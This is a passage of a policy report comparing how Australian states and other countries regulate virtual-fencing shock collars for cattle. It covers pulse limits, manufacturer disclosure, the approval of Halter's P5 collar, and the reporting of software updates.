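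Victoria also requires the following from the system.

- It must cut off cues when an animal gets too many or cannot respond.
- It must alert the farmer when an animal crosses the boundary, does not respond properly or stops moving, and when a cut-off or failsafe has activated.
- It must record each animal's location and the time and number of its cues and pulses, and be able to store the required data for up to three years.
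- It must have physical features, such as a suitable weight and break points, that limit injuries.

The minister can set a maximum for the energy, current, voltage or duration of the pulse by publishing a notice, and can approve a different maximum for one product. The power to limit current and duration is useful because energy alone is a poor guide to how much a shock hurts.

South Australia's version is regulation 8A, which also allows approvals of up to three years. It covers cattle, and the minister can add other species by notice. A collar must warn the animal and leave it enough time to move away before any pulse. It must let the animal enter the permitted area and move freely inside it without a pulse. When a farmer herds cattle with pulses, the boundary must move gradually, the cattle must never have to go faster than their normal walking pace, and the farmer may not deliberately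 separate one animal from the herd.

Both states set a minimum age of six months, and South Australia requires an older age if the maker specifies one. The age limit spares young calves the shock, but it also lets the calves of collared cows wander through the boundary while their mothers cannot. South Australia's regulation does not address the distress this can cause a cow.

South Australia requires each animal to have at least three days of training before regular use of the collars, or more if the manufacturer specifies longer. By the end, the animal must have "learnt to respond appropriately to the electrical stimuli". How many cattle would pass depends on the test. In the German herd of 171, 69 cattle did not reach a success ratio of 0.8 on any of 12 days, so a farmer using that ratio as the test would have had to take the collars off 40% of the herd.

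The wording also refers to the animal's response to the pulse, although her response to the warning matters most for her welfare. A deaf cow could pass this test by turning back every time she is shocked. An inspector could still object under other parts of the law, but a test based on the warning cue would identify the cow immediately.

The regulation bars a farmer from putting a shock collar on an animal that already wears another electrical device or collar, unless the minister exempts that device. This prevents two systems from shocking the same animal. It could also prevent a farmer from fitting an independent sensor to check the collar maker's records, though researchers with ethics approval have a separate exemption.

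### The limit of 0.5 joules

A notice published in the South Australian Government Gazette (2025) on 24 December limits each collar pulse to 0.5 J.

All the published settings fall within the limit. The limit is slightly above the strongest pulse that Verdon tested, so nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison at the legal maximum.

The notice does not cover the duration, current or number of pulses. One cow could legally receive 50 pulses of 0.4 J in a day, unless the minister attached a stricter condition to that product's approval. Of the three specifications discussed earlier, the notice matches the weakest-pulse rule, with a ceiling on pulse strength, but it lacks the limit on number that would protect an animal from repeated shocks.

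### What South Australia asks manufacturers to prove

Manufacturers have to tell the South Australian Government how many pulses their collars can give. Its *Application for Approval of a Virtual Fencing System in South Australia* has questions on most of the settings that Fisher and Cornish could not find in published trials.

| Subject | What the applicant must supply |
|---|---|
| Strength | Maximum energy of a pulse, and the range if it varies |
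| Timing | Maximum duration, and the shortest gap between pulses |
| Number | Most pulses in 24 hours, in any other period the system uses, and before it cuts off and sends an alert |
| Warning cue | Level, duration, interval before the pulse, and evidence that it does no harm |
| Learning | Training steps, the response rate required before normal use, and what happens to animals that do not learn |
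| Safeguards | Break points, cut-offs, failsafes, and how a paused collar comes back on |
| Data | What the system can record for each animal, how long the maker keeps it and who owns it |

Applicants also have to name the research behind their figures. Leaving out something important counts as giving false or misleading information, which is grounds for refusing an application or revoking an approval. These rules give the state far more information than a journalist or researcher can usually get.

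There are three gaps, though. One is that applicants must explain what determines the pulse's duration if it varies, but need only give the range for its energy. A manufacturer with an adaptive pulse could therefore report "0.1 to 0.45 J" without explaining when the controller raises the strength. That information matters more to a cow that ignores the pulse for some reason other than its strength.

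The questions on data cover what the collar can record, such as the time and number of pulses for each animal, but not what it has recorded. Halter could answer all of them without showing how many pulses its most-shocked cows get, even though it holds records from more than a million collars sold.

The applicant may also rely on any scientific literature or research data, including the company's own. The form does not require an independent trial or a trial of the version the company intends to sell. Officials can ask for more information and may well do so.

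Little money is available for checking. Application fees can pay an official to read an application, but hardly to test collars or visit farms. South Australia set its fee at A$6,000 for each 36 months of approval, to recover the cost of administering the rules. The form now lists A$6,198, or about A$2,000 a year for each product. Victoria charged A$6,505 in 2025–26.

### The evidence for Halter's P5

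Halter's P5 collar system was the first approved in both states. Victoria approved it on 18 February 2026, ten weeks after opening applications, and was considering a second product. The Victorian Government's *First Virtual Fencing Product Approved For Use* (2026) attributes the decision to "rigorous animal welfare testing" at Ellinbank, a state dairy research farm.

Two months earlier, the Victorian Government's *Victoria Gives Virtual Fencing the Green Light* (2025) had described the work at Ellinbank, which ran from July 2024 to May 2025, as a demonstration. The government reported that the cows adapted well and that their milk yield was "consistent with expectations", but it did not give the number of cows, pulse counts, stress measurements or a comparison with an electric fence. Milk yield shows little about pain or fear. The department may hold much better data, and publishing them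 would make the approval easier to judge.

Halter probably changed the pulse after much of this testing, since it was still publishing its old maximum in February 2025, seven months into the demonstration. If the Ellinbank collars followed that maximum, the cows there had not received today's strongest pulse by then, and may never have received it.

The test farm was also a dairy. Craig Piggott, Halter's founder, welcomed the Victorian approval as covering both dairy and beef cattle. Beef cattle often have less contact with people, and their calves usually stay with them, so results from dairy cows may not apply to them.

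South Australia approved the P5 for dairy and beef cattle at about the same time or later in 2026. *First virtual fencing system approved for use in South Australia*, an undated notice from the state's agriculture department, PIRSA, refers to "stringent approval criteria" but cites no test. Neither state seems to have published the application, which matters because the two approvals are the closest thing to an official judgement on an adaptive pulse.

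### Western Australia, Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory

Western Australia legalised virtual fencing in 2022 by exempting one product, eShepherd, from its list of banned devices. According to the Pastoralists & Graziers Association of Western Australia's *Information Paper* (2026), this was because the state had adequate data on shock strength, duration and frequency only for that system. If so, the state had data that the public did not, because the published eShepherd trials omit some of the limits as confidential.

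The association, which represents farmers, wants the state to replace the brand name with standards that any maker could meet. It compares the present rule to a safety law that permits only one brand of tyre, and it objects that farmers cannot choose Halter's health monitoring and herding. Some of its proposals are stricter than the rules in South Australia. It wants limits on how often collars can shock an animal, as well as on the strength and duration of the shocks, and an automatic cut-out when an animal keeps meeting the boundary or the collar loses its connection.

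The law also exempts eShepherd by name and sets no limits on its pulse, so Gallagher could presumably change the controller and keep the exemption. A competing product with a gentler pulse would still be illegal.

The association groups Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory with New Zealand as places that have, or are moving towards, rules that are based on welfare principles and do not specify a single product. According to Halter's *State of regulation in Australia*, the Northern Territory's new rules date from the second half of 2025. As of July 2026, the company listed commercial use as legal in every Australian state and territory, though some products may not be legal in all of them.

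### Europe, New Zealand and the United States

Norway allowed the collars for one group of animals at a time, starting with goats, the animals in Nofence's 2016 pilot. Australia's new laws start with cattle, the species with the most evidence.

The European Union has no law specific to virtual fencing. Its general directive on farm animals, 98/58/EC, forbids restricting an animal's movement in a way that causes unnecessary suffering or injury, and member states have applied this rule differently. Nofence sells collars in Ireland and Spain, where farmers are subject mainly to general welfare law. Sweden opened its market to the collars in January 2026.

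Germany's Animal Welfare Act prohibits devices that apply electric current directly to an animal to considerably restrict its natural behaviour or make it move, if they cause more than insignificant pain, suffering or harm. Whether a collar is legal under this rule depends partly on how much the pulse hurts. The German trials measured hormones and movement but did not measure pain directly. Other federal or state rules can allow exceptions. The German, Swiss and Danish herds described earlier all wore their collars for research. Switzerland is not in the EU and sets its own rules.

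New Zealand, where Halter began, relies on its Animal Welfare Act 1999. Regulations made in 2018 restrict hand-held electric prodders by species, weight and part of the body, but they were not written for collars. Veterinarians for Animal Welfare Aotearoa wrote a code of conduct to try to fill that gap, but companies are not required to follow it.

In the United States, the federal Animal Welfare Act does not cover animals raised for food or fibre, so collared cattle depend mostly on state cruelty laws for protection. Many of these laws exempt customary farming practices. The federal Bureau of Land Management, which is working with Halter in California, could still require pulse records from ranchers who use collars on its land.

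### Britain

The Animal Welfare Committee gave its opinion in October 2022, when British farmers were already using the collars. It recommended that makers publish their shock settings and that the government consider a process for approving products, in addition to the fixed limits on pulses and the in-person inspections described earlier.

The committee only advises, so ministers do not have to act. Britain still seems to have no approvals process. In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 still makes it an offence for farmers to cause an animal unnecessary suffering and requires them to meet their animals' needs. Wales has banned shock collars on dogs and cats since 2010, but the ban does not cover farm animals.

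Three years after the opinion, Australian states adopted several ideas similar to the committee's recommendations. South Australia set a maximum strength, Victoria requires cut-offs and alerts for animals that do not respond, and both states approve products. Neither makes companies publish their settings, though this recommendation would have been the cheapest to carry out.

Private standards can be stricter than the law. RSPCA Assured, a British label for farms that meet the RSPCA's welfare standards, bans virtual fencing on dairy farms in its scheme. A member dairy farmer who used the collars would not break the law, but would risk losing the label and any higher price that came with it.

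### Disclosure, harm data, updates and withdrawal

The regimes differ most in what officials can find out about the controller and what they can do after a product is on sale.

| Question | New South Wales | Victoria | South Australia | General welfare law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the maker disclose the controller? | Not before sale | Limits, safeguards and supporting evidence, to the state in confidence | Limits, safeguards and supporting evidence, to the state | No |
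| Must it report harm data? | It should keep welfare data for three years | If the approval requires it, possibly at set intervals | When the minister asks | No |
| Does a software update need new approval? | There is no approval | Not automatically, but the maker must report significant changes within 30 days | Not automatically, but the maker must report significant changes | No |
| Who can withdraw approval? | Nobody, as there is none | The minister, for example after a breach | The minister, at any time and for any reason | Nobody |

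No regime in the table requires a maker to hand over its code or a full description of its rules. Officials in the two approving states can see the limits on the pulse, but Agriculture Victoria promises in its *Application for the Approval of Electronic Collar Systems for Use on Cattle* to keep the information confidential. Outside experts may see it only if they are helping with the assessment and sign a confidentiality agreement. South Australia may pass applications to other governments and to the RSPCA's inspectors there, which could save a smaller state from repeating the work.

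Some secrecy is reasonable, since a rival could copy a good controller. But a company would probably lose little if the state published the maximum energy and the daily limit on pulses. Halter and Gallagher already publish the maximum energy.

South Australia's minister can demand a report or specific records from a collar's maker at any time, and Victoria can make regular reports a condition of approval. Under either power, officials could require every company to report the weekly distribution of electric pulses across animals in the same format, without any new law. Neither state's published material shows that officials have requested this data.

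In New South Wales, the records are meant for investigating concerns that somebody has already raised. This is the weakest point in an approach based on outcomes, because nobody is likely to complain about a cow that gets 15 pulses a week on a remote property.

South Australia also makes it an offence to tamper with a system so that it might record false information or harm an animal. The maximum penalty is A$5,000, the same as for a company that breaks the conditions of its approval or sells an unapproved system. That is less than the application fee, so a large company would worry much more about losing its approval.

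Victoria advises applicants to identify their product clearly "without restricting the approval to a specific model or version". This avoids a new application for every small change, which would be unworkable when Halter updates its collar software about once a fortnight. At that rate, a three-year approval could cover about 78 versions.

As its safeguard, Victoria requires the maker to report significant changes. A change is significant if the maker reasonably believes that it affects the assessment of the welfare and data requirements, so the maker judges first whether a change qualifies. It then has 30 days to report, and could release two more updates in that time.

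In Victoria, Halter would probably have to report a change like its increase in pulse energy from 0.18 J to 0.45 J, because it affects whether the pulse is the minimum necessary. South Australia requires notice of significant changes to the system's operation that differ "from the approval criteria". An increase that stays under 0.5 J arguably meets the criteria, so a company might conclude that it need not report it. The minister could remove the doubt by requiring companies to report any increase in the energy, duration or number of pulses for every product.

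In both states, the duty to report also covers planned changes, so officials could learn of an update before it reaches the animals. Neither state requires the maker to test the update on a few herds first.

South Australia's minister can vary, suspend or revoke an approval at any time, for any reason the minister thinks fit, and the maker must then tell every user as soon as reasonably practicable. Victoria's application form lists revocation, fines and prosecution as possible consequences of breaking the law or the approval's conditions. Western Australia would have to amend its regulations to remove eShepherd. In New South Wales, and wherever only general cruelty laws apply, the authorities can prosecute a person but have no approval to cancel.

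The power to revoke an approval is hard to use once farms depend on the collars. A dairy farmer who has taken down the internal wires and relies on collars to hold 500 cows cannot put the wires back overnight, and a sudden ban could leave the herd short of managed grass. The longer a product is on sale, the more farms would be in this position, and the more reluctant a minister would be to act. Suspending a single update and making the company return to the previous version would be much less disruptive. South Australia's power to vary an approval seems wide enough for this, if the company has kept the old version and can identify which collars are running the new one.
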